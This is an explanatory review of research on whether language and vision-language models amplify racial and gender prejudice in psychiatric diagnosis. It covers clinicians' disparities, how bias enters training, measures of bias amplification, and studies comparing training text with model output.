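# Do language and vision-language models amplify prejudice in mental-health assessment?

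## Prejudice in psychiatric care and how models could learn it

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn to predict the next piece of text from very large amounts of text, and developers usually then train them to follow instructions. Vision-language models (VLMs) learn from both images and text and can answer questions about either. Researchers and companies have proposed or built tools on such models for mental-health assessment, which means judging from what a person says, writes or shows whether they have a disorder, which one, how severe it is and what care they need. Psychiatry has a long record of judging people differently by race, sex and class, and much of that record is in the text the models learn from. Many papers say that the models amplify these prejudices, meaning roughly that the gap between groups is wider in the models' output than in the data that went into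 them. This is a stronger claim than that the models are biased, and it needs different evidence.

In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) gave ten LLMs from five developers written descriptions of patients with symptoms such as weight loss, eating little and social withdrawal, and asked for a single diagnosis in each case. The clinical text was the same word for word, and only the opening lines differed, describing the patient as Black or White. When the symptoms were ambiguous, the models diagnosed major depressive disorder in 62% of the Black patients and 24.8% of the White patients. When the symptoms clearly met the criteria for anorexia nervosa, nearly every diagnosis was anorexia, whoever the patient was. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind those in use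 in December 2026.

So stated identity moved the diagnosis only where the symptoms left room for it. In psychiatry they often do.

### What assessment involves

Assessment includes screening, diagnosis, severity rating and triage. Screening is a quick check of many people to find those who may have a disorder. Diagnosis means matching a person's symptoms and history against written criteria, which in the United States usually come from the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*. A severity rating measures how bad the condition is, and triage means deciding how soon the person needs care and what kind.

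Much of the screening and rating of depression relies on two short questionnaires, the PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) and the PHQ-8. On the PHQ-9, people rate how often nine symptoms have troubled them over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", giving a total between 0 and 27. A score of 10 is the usual threshold for probable depression, and the mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe bands start at 5, 10, 15 and 20. The PHQ-8 omits the question about thoughts of death or self-harm, so its maximum score is 24. Researchers who test a model often treat the PHQ score as the correct answer, but it is a self-report, and people differ in what they notice and admit.

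Most psychiatric disorders have no laboratory test, so diagnosis relies heavily on the clinician's judgement. A clinician who suspects schizophrenia has to decide whether a patient's wariness is paranoia or a reasonable response to the hospital, and whether flat speech is a symptom, exhaustion or reserve towards a stranger. The clinician's expectations about people like the patient can influence these decisions.

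### The human record

Schizophrenia has the most thoroughly documented disparity (a difference between groups, whatever its cause). *Meta-analysis of Black vs. White racial disparity in schizophrenia diagnosis* (Olbert, Nagendra and Buck, 2018) pooled 55 American samples and found that the odds of the diagnosis were 2.42 times as high for Black people as for White people. Odds are the number of people with the diagnosis divided by the number without it. A later meta-analysis, *Ethnoracial Risk Variation Across the Psychosis Continuum in the US* (van der Ven, Olino and colleagues, 2024), found a ratio of 2.07. Results varied widely among the studies in both meta-analyses, so the ratio in any given hospital may differ from either figure.

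The usual explanation is that clinicians misdiagnose Black patients, seeing psychosis where they would see a mood disorder in White patients. McCalla and colleagues cite some direct support from a study of an outpatient clinic, in which African American patients diagnosed with schizophrenia were more likely than White patients with the same diagnosis to screen positive for fairly severe depression. This suggests that clinicians had overlooked the depression.

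If loose judgement fully explained the gap, asking a fixed set of questions should shrink it. Olbert and colleagues tested this by comparing studies that used structured interviews with studies that did not. The odds ratio was 1.77 with structured interviews and 2.43 without, but the difference was not statistically significant. Structured interviews may help a little, but they do not close the gap. However, *The weaponization of medicine* points out that nobody knows whether those interviews suited the culture of the people answering them.

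Children's diagnoses show a similar pattern. Shalaby, Sengupta and Williams (2024), in *Large-scale analysis reveals racial disparities in the prevalence of ADHD*, used records from 50 American healthcare organisations. White patients were about 26% more likely than Black patients to have a diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and about 61% less likely to have one of conduct disorder, a label for persistent aggression and rule-breaking. Unlike an ADHD diagnosis, a conduct disorder diagnosis comes close to describing a bad character. The records alone cannot show how much of the difference came from patients' behaviour and how much from the way clinicians interpreted it.

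With eating disorders, the error tends to be a missed diagnosis. Sonneville and Lipson (2018), in *Disparities in eating disorder diagnosis and treatment*, surveyed students at 12 American colleges and identified 1,747 whose questionnaire answers showed symptoms of an eating disorder. Only 10.5% of them had ever received a diagnosis. Women had 4.66 times the odds of men of having been diagnosed, with a wide margin of error (1.80 to 12.11), and White students had 1.81 times the odds of students of colour. The study found no clear difference in diagnosis between students from affluent families and others, but affluent students had 1.89 times the odds of having had treatment in the past year. This design is stronger than a count of diagnoses because a questionnaire, rather than a clinician, established who had symptoms. However, women were also about twice as likely as men to think that they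 needed help, so part of the sex gap arises before patients see a clinician.

The evidence on depression and sex is weaker. McCalla and colleagues summarise literature in which clinicians diagnose depression more readily in women than in men with the same symptoms or scores. Depressed men more often show irritability, aggression or heavy drinking, while both the diagnostic criteria and the screening tools emphasise sadness and hopelessness. If that is right, questionnaire scores are not a neutral measure either, and a model that matched them perfectly would still miss depression in some men.

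### Prejudice, illness and access

Diagnosis rates can differ between groups even when clinicians assess patients without prejudice. The groups may differ in how often they fall ill, whether they get care, and where they get it.

There is reason to think that some of the racial difference in psychosis is real. Van der Ven and colleagues examined surveys that ask the general public about experiences such as hearing voices, and so don't depend on clinicians' judgment. In one set of national surveys, 15.3% of Black Americans reported such experiences, compared with 9.7% of White Americans. The questionnaires have limitations too. On one screening form, Black respondents who were not at high clinical risk scored as high as people who were, or higher. Poverty seems to account for part of the gap. *From Womb to Neighborhood*, a review of the social causes of psychosis in the United States, describes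 a Californian birth cohort in which Black members had three times the risk of a schizophrenia-spectrum diagnosis. Adjusting for socioeconomic status reduced this to 1.92 times the risk, which was only borderline statistically significant.

Van der Ven and colleagues include discrimination, trauma and poor neighbourhoods among their proposed causes of the higher rates, so racism may produce real illness as well as false diagnoses. These problems need different remedies. A clinic can correct a habit of misreading Black patients, but diagnosing fewer of them would not correct a true difference in illness and would leave sick people without care.

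Access to care affects which patients appear in medical records and what condition they are in. Black patients in the United States are more likely than others to receive a first schizophrenia diagnosis in an emergency department, where staff decide quickly and often without knowing the patient, and they are less likely to reach specialist early care. When a trainee psychiatrist or a model learns about psychosis from hospital files, the examples of Black patients will therefore come disproportionately from moments of crisis.

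### What clinicians write down

Medical records contain descriptions of patients as well as diagnoses. Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, searched 40,113 notes from a Chicago medical centre for fifteen words and their variants, such as "noncompliant", "agitated" and "refused", and trained a classifier to tell whether each use was a criticism of the patient. About 8% of patients had at least one negative descriptor. The odds were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, after adjustment for age, insurance, other illnesses and other factors. Psychiatric illness is unlikely to explain the difference, because the ratio was 2.88 when the researchers excluded everyone with a mental-health, delirium or substance-use diagnosis. These were general medical notes from one centre, but *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* (2025)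 also found higher odds of stigmatising language for Black patients.

How common stigmatizing language is depends heavily on the definition. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that found it in 42.8% to 59.1% of notes, depending on note type.

The evidence from psychiatric notes is more mixed. In *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry*, Valentine, Lepow and colleagues (2026) used a small LLM to label each sentence in the first psychiatric emergency note of 29,005 patients as negative, neutral or positive from the patient's point of view. Black patients' notes had fewer negative sentences than those of most groups, but they were also shorter, so their share of negative sentences was among the highest, at 24%. A high share was associated with a schizophrenia diagnosis, and once the analysis included that share,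 being Black no longer predicted the diagnosis by itself.

The authors treat the share of negative sentences as a sign of clinician bias, but it could equally be a sign of severe illness, since a faithful description of acute psychosis is unpleasant to read. They argue that the measure largely excludes severity because the LLM refused to label the most explicit sentences. This argument is weak, since fewer than 1% of sentences went unlabelled. The study does show that tone, race and diagnosis are correlated in the notes, and a model trained on such notes could learn the association whatever its cause.

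*Words Matter* (2026) reviews experiments in which clinicians who read a case written in stigmatising language thought worse of the patient than those who read a neutral version. Clinicians who write prejudiced notes can therefore pass that prejudice on to colleagues on the next shift, who may treat the notes as evidence.

### How a model is trained, and where prejudice could enter

Pre-training, the first stage of training, adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it better predicts each next piece of text in web pages, books and papers. This procedure does not separate medical knowledge from prejudice. If published cases mention schizophrenia more often beside the words "Black man", the model learns that association, whether the reason was misdiagnosis, a real difference in illness or an author's choice of which case to write up. White patients make up about 70% of the samples in eating-disorder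 research, according to McCalla and colleagues, so a model also has much less to learn from about other patients.

*Hurtful Words* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from SciBERT, an early and small model trained on scientific papers to fill in missing words. The test sentence described a patient who became belligerent and violent and was sent to a place left blank. The model filled the blank with "hospital" when the patient was White and "prison" when the patient was Black. SciBERT had not trained on hospital notes, so such notes cannot be the source of this difference.

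Some developers then continue the training on clinical text. Zhang and colleagues did so with SciBERT, using notes from an intensive-care database at a Boston hospital. They wrote template sentences on eight topics, including one about a 45-year-old with a history of schizophrenia, and compared how readily the model filled a blank with a male or a female word. The difference was significant on two topics before the extra training and on seven afterwards. The model mostly moved towards male words, on topics where men were the majority in the notes. On mental illness, however, it went from favouring female words to favouring male ones, even though women were 51.6% of the patients whose notes mentioned it. Copying the frequencies in the notes does not explain that change, and they did not try to separate the possible causes.

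A developer can also train a model to predict the diagnoses in patient files, which treats those diagnoses as correct. If doctors missed a man's eating disorder, the data record him as not having one, and the model scores better if it misses the disorder in similar men.

In the last stage, people compare pairs of answers, a second program learns to predict which they prefer, and the developer adjusts the LLM towards answers that the program rates highly. Raters who find a stereotyped answer more natural will reward it. Raters may also push the LLM the other way. McCalla and colleagues found that their models diagnosed both anorexia and depression less often in women than in men, and suggest that training against gender stereotypes could have overshot. They present both ideas as hypotheses and test neither.

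A VLM combines a language model with a component that turns images into numbers the language model can use. Developers train the two together on images with captions, then on questions and answers about images. Captions reflect their writers' assumptions, so one person may write "angry man" where another would write "tired man". Associations learned by the language part can also override what the image shows. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 test in which this happened with gender associations in VL-BERT, an early VLM. Either problem could cause a VLM to misjudge mood from a face.

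Prejudice can also come from the notes a model is given after training. If a clinic asks a model to summarise a note that calls a patient "noncompliant", even a model with no learned bias may repeat the word in its summary. The summary then goes into the record, where clinicians and later models will read it.

Because prejudice can enter a model in many ways, a disparity in the model's output does not by itself show where it came from. If the case texts for the two patients at the start match, as McCalla and colleagues say they do, then the stated identity changed the diagnosis, but they acknowledge that their design cannot show why. The models gave Black patients fewer anorexia diagnoses than White patients (15.6% against 25.4%), which is consistent with the record of human clinicians. However, the models diagnosed depression more often in Black patients, whereas clinicians have tended to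 overlook it.

The averages also hide a difference between the sexes. None of the 720 answers for White women was depression, so about half of those for White men must have been. In the paper's statistical model, Black men had roughly half the odds of a depression diagnosis that White men had, the reverse of the headline result. The clinical literature gives no reason to expect that pattern. Stereotypes from the web, skewed case reports, over-correction by raters or some quirk of the case texts might each have contributed, but the diagnoses alone cannot show which did.

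## What counts as amplification and how it is measured

A claim that a model amplifies prejudice compares the gap between groups in the model's output with the gap in a baseline, such as clinicians' diagnoses or the model's training data. Many papers leave out the baseline. In McCalla and colleagues' ambiguous cases, models diagnosed depression 37 percentage points more often in Black patients than in White patients, but the size of that gap alone does not show amplification. Clinicians show the opposite gap, diagnosing it more often in White patients. The gap in the training data is unknown because the companies behind models such as GPT-4o do not publish that data.

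### The choice of reference

Researchers compare models with their training data, with the true rates in the population, or with clinicians. A comparison with training data shows what the training process added. The simplest formula is in *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on the automated scoring of English learners' work:

amplification = gap in the model's predictions − gap in the training data

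A comparison with the population shows whether a model exaggerates a real difference in illness. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) makes a similar comparison for diabetes. It gives Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, a patient's race or gender and no clinical facts, then compares its answers with American prevalence figures. The model sometimes ranked the groups in the same order as the figures. A comparison with clinicians is the most useful in practice, because it shows what would change for patients if a clinic used a model instead. This comparison is cleanest when the clinicians and the model assess the same cases.

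The choice can decide the answer. Olbert and colleagues' odds ratio of 2.42 for schizophrenia came from clinicians' diagnoses, while the survey figures on psychotic experiences from van der Ven and colleagues work out as an odds ratio of only about 1.7. A model with an odds ratio of 2 would exaggerate the survey gap and show a smaller gap than clinicians do. (Psychotic experiences are far more common than schizophrenia, so the survey figure is only a rough stand-in for the true rate.)

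Four terms describe how a model's gap between groups compares with the gap in the reference. Suppose the reference shows a disorder in 30% of Black patients and 20% of White patients. A model shows reproduction if it finds the disorder in about 30% of Black patients and 20% of White patients. It shows amplification, a larger gap in the same direction, if those figures are 40% and 20%. It shows attenuation, a smaller gap in the same direction, if they are 24% and 20%, and reversal, a gap in the opposite direction, if they are 18% and 22%.

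Whether a model appears to amplify a gap can also depend on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. If the reference rates for two groups are 10% and 5% and the model's are 40% and 30%, the difference has doubled from 5 points to 10, while the ratio has fallen from 2 to 1.33. Both descriptions are correct, and a paper that reports only one can make the model look better or worse.

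Papers do not use "amplification" consistently. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, counts a result as amplification when the model's gap points the opposite way from the gap in its training notes, which is reversal as defined above. Chiang, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR_XAI*, a test of VLMs on depression, use "amplifying" for a gap that widened after they changed the instructions, so their reference is the same model before the change. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) makes a much broader claim, that effects in LLM output are typically "exaggerated relative to the training data and the humans who produced it". The comparison with the training data and the comparison with humans each need their own evidence.

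Many of the tests in psychiatry use counterfactual vignettes, in which researchers give a model the same case several times and change only the patient's identity. The symptoms are identical, so the gap between the model's answers should be zero, and any gap shows that the model used the patient's identity. Showing amplification also requires an outside reference, because the gap in the training text, or among clinicians reading the same cases, might be larger still. If clinicians showed a 50-point gap on the cases where the models showed a 37-point gap, the models would be attenuating the clinicians' prejudice.

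The vignette also simplifies the idea behind it, counterfactual fairness. Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* that this requires the same decision for a person and for their counterpart in another group, who also differs in whatever follows from group membership. But replacing "White" with "Black" in the first line leaves the rest of the patient's life as it was.

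### Measuring amplification against training data

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, proposed the measure on which much later work builds. Their models looked at photographs and labelled both the activity and the gender of the person doing it. For an activity *o* and a gender *g*, the bias score is

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / [sum of c(o, g′) over all genders g′]

where c(o, g) is the number of images that combine the two. For cooking and women, b is the share of cooking images that show a woman. The researchers calculate it from the training labels and again from the model's predictions on new images. They then take the pairs in which the training share was above an even split, add up the changes in b, and divide by the number of activities.

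In the paper's example, women appear in 66% of the cooking images in the training data and 84% of the images the model labels as cooking, a rise of 0.18. Suppose driving were the only other activity, and men appeared in 70% of the driving images in the training data and 68% of those the model labels as driving, a change of −0.02. The mean amplification would then be (0.18 − 0.02) / 2 = 0.08.

Zhao and colleagues found a mean amplification of 0.05 on a real image collection covering 212 activities, and 0.036 on a second collection covering 66 kinds of object. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, but it averaged 0.072 among those in which one gender already had more than 70% of the images.

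Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, reanalysed the predictions for the 66 objects and found that almost all of the measured amplification came from the model's general tendency to predict "man" and had little to do with particular objects. The model labelled 75.6% of the images as showing men, when the true figure was 71.2%. When they moved the cut-off for the label "man" until the two figures matched, the measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

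They also found that the 2017 measure goes wrong when one group is much larger than the other. Men were about 2.5 times as common as women in these images, and they appeared in 56% of the images with an oven. The formula therefore classes ovens as a male object, although men appeared with ovens less often than expected from their share of the images. When the trained model exaggerated the real pattern by linking ovens more strongly with women, the formula gave −0.10, which wrongly indicates that the bias shrank.

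The measure also mixes two kinds of error. The share of men among predicted keyboard images rose from 70% to 83%. The rise could mean that a man in the image made the model more likely to report a keyboard, or that a keyboard made it more likely to report a man. The second explanation was right, since the model reported too few keyboards in images of men.

The directional measure keeps the two apart. For the effect of group on label, it starts from

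Δ = P(model assigns the label | group) − P(label is correct | group)

The formula flips the sign of Δ for any group that has the label less often than chance would predict, then averages over all groups and labels. A second version measures the effect of label on group. The first version suits most mental-health assessment, because a clinic usually knows the patient's sex and wants the diagnosis.

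In a hypothetical clinic with 100 women and 100 men, 40 women and 20 men have depression according to the records. A model flags 48 women and 20 men. Δ is 0.08 for women and 0 for men, so the directional score is 0.04. The simpler measure in *BRIDGE the Gap* subtracts the gap between women and men in the records from the gap in the model's flags, which gives 28 − 20 = 8 percentage points. Both figures describe the same excess, and the directional score is half as large only because it averages over two groups.

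Wang and Russakovsky's clearest demonstration of why the reference matters used FitBERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, to choose pronouns for sentences about occupations. These sentences have no correct answer, so the researchers had to choose a reference. The model's answers stayed the same, but its bias amplification score changed with the reference. The score was 0.137 if "he" and "she" should be equally common, and 0.037 compared with how often the words occur together in Wikipedia, part of the model's training data. Compared with the actual share of men and women in those jobs in the United States, it was −0.125, which means no amplification. That negative score does not show that the model was unbiased, because it leaned towards "he" overall, which widened the gap in some occupations and narrowed it in others.

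These scores are also unstable. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can produce equally accurate models with noticeably different amplification. Wang and Russakovsky reviewed 48 fairness papers from major conferences and found that 25 reported a fairness measure without any margin of error.

### When prompts and training text do not match

Even with the training data in hand, a researcher has to decide which part of it to compare with the model. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion, a model that produces images from written descriptions and whose training data is public. They requested pictures of people in 62 occupations, with prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and used a second model to classify the apparent gender of each face. Their score for an occupation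 is

|% female in generated images − 50| − |% female in training images − 50|

About 25% of the training images for "engineer" showed women, compared with 10% of the generated ones. These shares are 25 and 40 points below an even split, so the score is 40 − 25 = 15 points, which looks like clear amplification.

But many training captions state the person's gender, unlike the prompts. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. For example, 68% of the captions for female mechanics mentioned it, compared with 30% of those for male mechanics. In male-dominated jobs, women are therefore overrepresented among images whose captions mention gender. Among engineer images whose captions had no gender words, and so resembled the prompts, 10% showed women. The model's output had the same share, so there was no amplification by that comparison.

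Across all occupations, the average amplification score was 12.57 points at first. It fell to 8.66 when Seshadri and colleagues left out captions with gender words, and to 4.35 when they also chose captions worded like the prompts. When they used the training captions as prompts, it was 0.68. That last figure slightly understates amplification because many of those captions specified which gender to draw. Among captions that did not, the score was 2.05. Some amplification remained, but most of the original score came from differences between the training captions and the prompts.

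Someone who types "engineer" still gets men in nine of every ten pictures. But the model was mostly copying the part of its data that matched the request, which changes the explanation and therefore the remedy.

The same problem probably exists in psychiatry, although this is an inference from work on images. A vignette usually states the patient's race in its first line. If clinicians writing case reports mention race mainly when they think it bears on the diagnosis, the reports that mention race will show a stronger link between race and diagnosis than the whole literature does. A model that accurately learned the link from those reports would seem to amplify it when compared with the whole literature. A fair comparison would use training texts that introduce patients the way the vignette does.

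### Why a model would exaggerate its data

One way a model can amplify a disparity, even if it learns its training data exactly, is by always giving the most likely answer. Suppose that, among patients with the same symptoms in the training data, 55% of one group and 45% of another have depression. A model that learns these rates but always gives the likelier answer will diagnose depression in every such patient in the first group and none in the second, widening the gap from 10 percentage points to 100. If the model instead picked its answers at random in proportion to the probabilities, it would reproduce the original gap.

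LLMs often behave more like the first case. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports that they tend to settle on the same answer even when many are valid. This can easily happen in vignette studies that require a single diagnosis, as McCalla and colleagues' study did.

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, looked for other causes with an artificial task in which they controlled the bias. They trained image classifiers to sort pictures into two classes, and created two groups by inverting some of the pictures, as in a photographic negative. Inversion didn't change what a picture showed, but the researchers could link it to the class as strongly as they liked, for example by inverting 20% of the pictures in one class and 80% in the other. They measured amplification with the directional formula while varying the strength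 of the link, the size of the model, the amount of training data and the length of training.

The models consistently amplified the bias except when there was no link, which left nothing to amplify, or a perfect link, which left no room for amplification. Larger models amplified it more than medium-sized ones, but very small models could amplify it most, probably because they could learn only the easiest cue. Both very small and very large training sets reduced amplification. The effect was strongest early in training, when checking for inversion was the quickest way to improve accuracy, and mostly faded as the models learned to recognise the objects.

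Inversion is easy to spot, and Hall and colleagues suspected that this explained their results. They tested this by swapping the roles, so that the models had to classify pictures as inverted or not, and the object in each picture defined the group. Early in training, the models now showed less bias than the data. In another experiment, they blended two pictures, one determining the class and the other the group, and varied how visible each was. When the group picture was faint, the models reduced the bias. Amplification appeared mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class.

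In psychiatric assessment, the patient's group is often easy to identify when the diagnosis is not. The phrase "a 24-year-old Black man" is easy to read, but even specialists may be unsure how to diagnose someone who is withdrawn, eating little and losing weight. McCalla and colleagues' results fit this account, since stated identity made a difference in the ambiguous cases and almost none in the clear ones. If the account is right, amplification may also be lower in recordings or transcripts where the patient's group is hard to detect.

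There are good reasons to be cautious about this inference. Hall and colleagues studied small image classifiers that chose between two classes, and they suggest language models for further work. They trained their classifiers directly on the labels they later tested, whereas a general-purpose LLM learns about depression from many kinds of text. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) finds that LLMs' biases correlate with how often words occur together in their training text, but this correlation is as compatible with reproduction as with amplification. The account also fails to predict the direction of the gap, which in McCalla and colleagues' study was the opposite of clinicians' habits.

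Mathematical work supports the view that amplification depends on how developers build and train a model. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) analyses simplified linear models and uses yet another baseline for measuring amplification. It compares the gap in error between groups when one model learns from everybody with the gap when each group has its own model. Sharing a model could widen the gap even when the groups were the same size, and the effect varied with model size and training time. These results give no reason to assume that amplification steadily grows or shrinks as models get larger.

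### Measures of the gap between groups

Most tests of models for mental-health assessment report a gap between groups but do not mention training data. The same invented clinic can illustrate the usual measures if we assume its records are correct.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Patients with depression | 40 | 20 |
| Flagged, with depression | 36 | 12 |
| Flagged, without depression | 12 | 8 |
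| Total flagged | 48 | 20 |

The model is right about 84 women and 84 men, so its accuracy is the same for both, but the other measures show that equal accuracy means little here.

**Odds ratio.** If p is the share of a group that the model flags,

odds ratio = [p(women) / (1 − p(women))] / [p(men) / (1 − p(men))]

This gives (48/52) / (20/80) = 3.69. The same calculation on the records gives 2.67, so the model amplifies the gap in the records. An odds ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of rates. Women in the records are twice as likely as men to have depression, even though the odds ratio is 2.67.

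**Disparate impact ratio.** This is the ratio of the rates themselves:

disparate impact ratio = P(flagged | men) / P(flagged | women)

Here the ratio is 20/48 = 0.42, and 1 would mean equal rates. The measure comes from American employment law, where regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign that a hiring process disadvantages a group. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) turned that rule of thumb into a test for algorithms. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) points out that a legal case needs a suitable statistical test and evidence of a causal link, so the ratio is not itself the legal test. The ratio is also erratic in small samples. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) gives the example of an employer who selects 40% of the men and 30% of the women, for a ratio of 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold. If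 ten of each apply, that means four men and three women, and selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to 1.

A more serious problem in medicine is that groups can differ in how often they are ill, so a model that matched the clinic's records perfectly would still score 0.5 and fail. It is also not always clear which group a low ratio harms, because being flagged for depression may lead to treatment, while a wrong label of schizophrenia can do lasting harm.

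**Equal-opportunity gap.** Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed comparing only people for whom the correct answer is yes:

equal-opportunity gap = |P(flagged | depressed, women) − P(flagged | depressed, men)|

The model detects depression in 36 of the 40 women who have it (90%) and 12 of the 20 men who have it (60%), so the gap is 0.30. A perfect model would have no gap, whatever the true rates of depression among women and men. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, readers also need the two detection rates to see which group the model misses more often.

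**Equalized odds.** This stricter standard, also from Hardt and colleagues, requires equal detection rates and equal rates of false alarms:

P(flagged | depressed, women) = P(flagged | depressed, men)

P(flagged | not depressed, women) = P(flagged | not depressed, men)

Among people without depression, the model falsely flags 12 of the 60 women (20%) and 8 of the 80 men (10%). It fails both parts of this standard. A model that flagged everybody would pass both, so neither the standard nor the equal-opportunity gap is very informative without a measure of accuracy.

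Errors of this kind also produce amplification against labels. The model wrongly classifies 12 women as depressed and misses 4 who are, which raises the total for women by 8. Among men it wrongly classifies 8 as depressed and misses 8, so the total does not change. The difference between these two changes is the 8 points of amplification calculated earlier.

Errors can cancel out, as they did for the men, so a model can harm one group without amplifying anything. If it flagged 40 women and 20 men as depressed, matching the totals in the records, but found 36 of the 40 depressed women and only 10 of the 20 depressed men, its amplification would be zero and its equal-opportunity gap 0.40. Wang and Russakovsky found a real case in COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Its scores showed almost no racial amplification, but false alarms were much more common for one racial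 group than for the other. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) trained a simple statistical model on the COMPAS dataset, compared the disparate impact ratios of the data and the predictions, and found that the predictions were more biased. The two results do not contradict each other, because they come from different models and measures, but either could be reported on its own in a headline about whether AI amplifies bias in the courts.

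## Training text compared with model output

The most direct way to test whether training amplifies prejudice is to compare the strength of an association in a model's training text with its strength in the model's output. Few researchers have done this, because few developers publish their training data. The existing studies deal mostly with physical diseases, the wording of hospital notes, or occupations. One includes mental illness as a single broad category, and another includes it in a set of template sentences. These studies show how model output relates to training text in general, but they provide only weak evidence about psychiatric diagnoses.

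### Race and disease in web text

Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Seeds of Stereotypes*, counted how often web text mentions race or gender near the name of a disease. Their corpus was RedPajama, a public collection of 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) modeled on the training data of Meta's open model LLaMA. For each of 18 diseases, they searched about 50 words on either side of the name and calculated each racial or gender group's share of the mentions. They compared these shares with estimates of who has the disease in the United States, and with the patients that the 2023 model GPT-4 had invented when another team asked it to write a case of each disease.

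Only 8.23% of disease mentions had a word for race nearby. Of these matches, 45.7% were for Black people, who make up about 12% of the American population, and 37.7% were for White people, who make up about 58%. These figures are a poor guide to what the text implies about illness, because "Black" is also a colour and writers often leave out a patient's race when the patient is White, expecting readers to assume it.

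For several diseases, GPT-4 exaggerated a pattern already present in the RedPajama training text. The text overstated the share of patients with hypertension, prostate cancer, HIV, lupus and sarcoidosis who were Black, and GPT-4 overstated it further. The text slightly overstated the share of hepatitis B patients who were Asian, and GPT-4's cases overstated it greatly. However, the text understated the share of tuberculosis patients who were Hispanic, while GPT-4 overstated it. Hansen and colleagues call their results mixed on whether frequency in the training text determines what a model produces.

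Some of the excess may arise because LLMs tend to give the most likely answer, but that would not explain the tuberculosis result. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model might form such an association indirectly, for example by linking race with poverty and poverty with illness.

The diseases they discuss are all physical, and so are the ten that *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)* (2026) took from the same list for a later test of racial bias. RedPajama is only a stand-in for GPT-4's real training data, so a difference between RedPajama and GPT-4's output could simply mean that GPT-4 learned from other text.

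Counting nearby words is a crude method, but it captures information that models can use. *Counting Clues* (2025) tested a program that answers medical exam questions by checking how often the concepts in a question appear with each possible diagnosis in a body of text. On diagnostic questions, it was about as accurate as LLMs trained on the same text. Combining the program with an LLM worked better than using either alone, which suggests that the LLM used the text differently. Word counts are therefore a sensible baseline for what a model could have learned, but a difference between the counts and a model's answers is not necessarily an error.

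### Open models with a known corpus

*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) studied models whose actual training text was available. It used two families of open models, Pythia and Mamba, trained only on The Pile, an 825-gigabyte public collection of English text. The largest model had 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards.

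For each of 89 diseases, they counted how often the disease's name appeared within 250 tokens of words for each racial group and gender, and ranked the groups by the count. To get a model's ranking, they wrote ten sentence templates stating that a disease is common in some group, such as "[disease] patients are usually [group]". They filled in each group, calculated the probability the model assigned to the resulting sentence, and averaged over the ten templates.

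The models often ranked racial groups differently from The Pile. White people came first in The Pile for 87 of the 89 diseases, but the models put Black people first for many of them. Hispanic people came second from last in the models' rankings for almost every disease, while Indigenous people held that place in The Pile for 86 of the 89. On gender, larger models followed The Pile less closely than smaller ones did. The models' rankings had almost no correlation with actual American disease rates and were still usually closer to The Pile.

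Chen and colleagues found consistent official rates for only 15 of the diseases. One of these was "mental illness", with no breakdown by disorder. A single category can hide differences between disorders, since American clinicians diagnose schizophrenia more often in Black patients and tend to overlook depression in them. The table shows the figures for mental illness and the ranking from Llama 3 70B, a larger model from 2024 with different training data.

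| Group | Mentions near mental illness in The Pile | American rate per 10,000 people | Rank in Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80,879 | 2,390 | 2nd |
| Black | 64,684 | 2,140 | 3rd |
| Hispanic | 16,558 | 2,070 | 5th |
| Asian | 11,649 | 1,640 | 1st |
| Indigenous | 12,516 | 2,660 | 4th |
| Men | 514,463 | 1,810 | 2nd |
| Women | 452,074 | 2,720 | 1st |

The Pile has 80 mentions of Black people near mental illness for every 100 of White people. This is the highest ratio for any of the 15 conditions; the others range from 45 to 68. It is also far above the ratio among patients. The official rates, combined with the population shares that Hansen and colleagues cite, imply that about 19 Black people have a mental illness for every 100 White people who do. Models trained on The Pile therefore learn from text about mental illness that mentions Black people unusually often.

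It is hard to tell how much of this is a real feature of the text. Writers tend to leave out race when the patient is White, which would raise the ratio for every condition. The counts also include phrases such as "white blood cells", which probably occur more often near physical diseases and would lower the ratio for those. The gender counts have less of this problem. In The Pile, men appear more often than women near mentions of mental illness, although American women have the higher rate of mental illness.

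Llama 3 70B ranked Asian people first of five racial groups for mental illness, although their actual rate is the lowest. The model ranked them first for all 89 diseases, so the result probably doesn't reflect a stereotype specific to mental illness. The version tuned to follow instructions did the same in English, but for every disease it ranked White people first in Spanish and Black people first in French. The ranking evidently depends on how readily the model produces each group's name in a given language, and hardly at all on the disease. Wang and Russakovsky traced almost all the amplification in one set of photographs to a similar general tendency.

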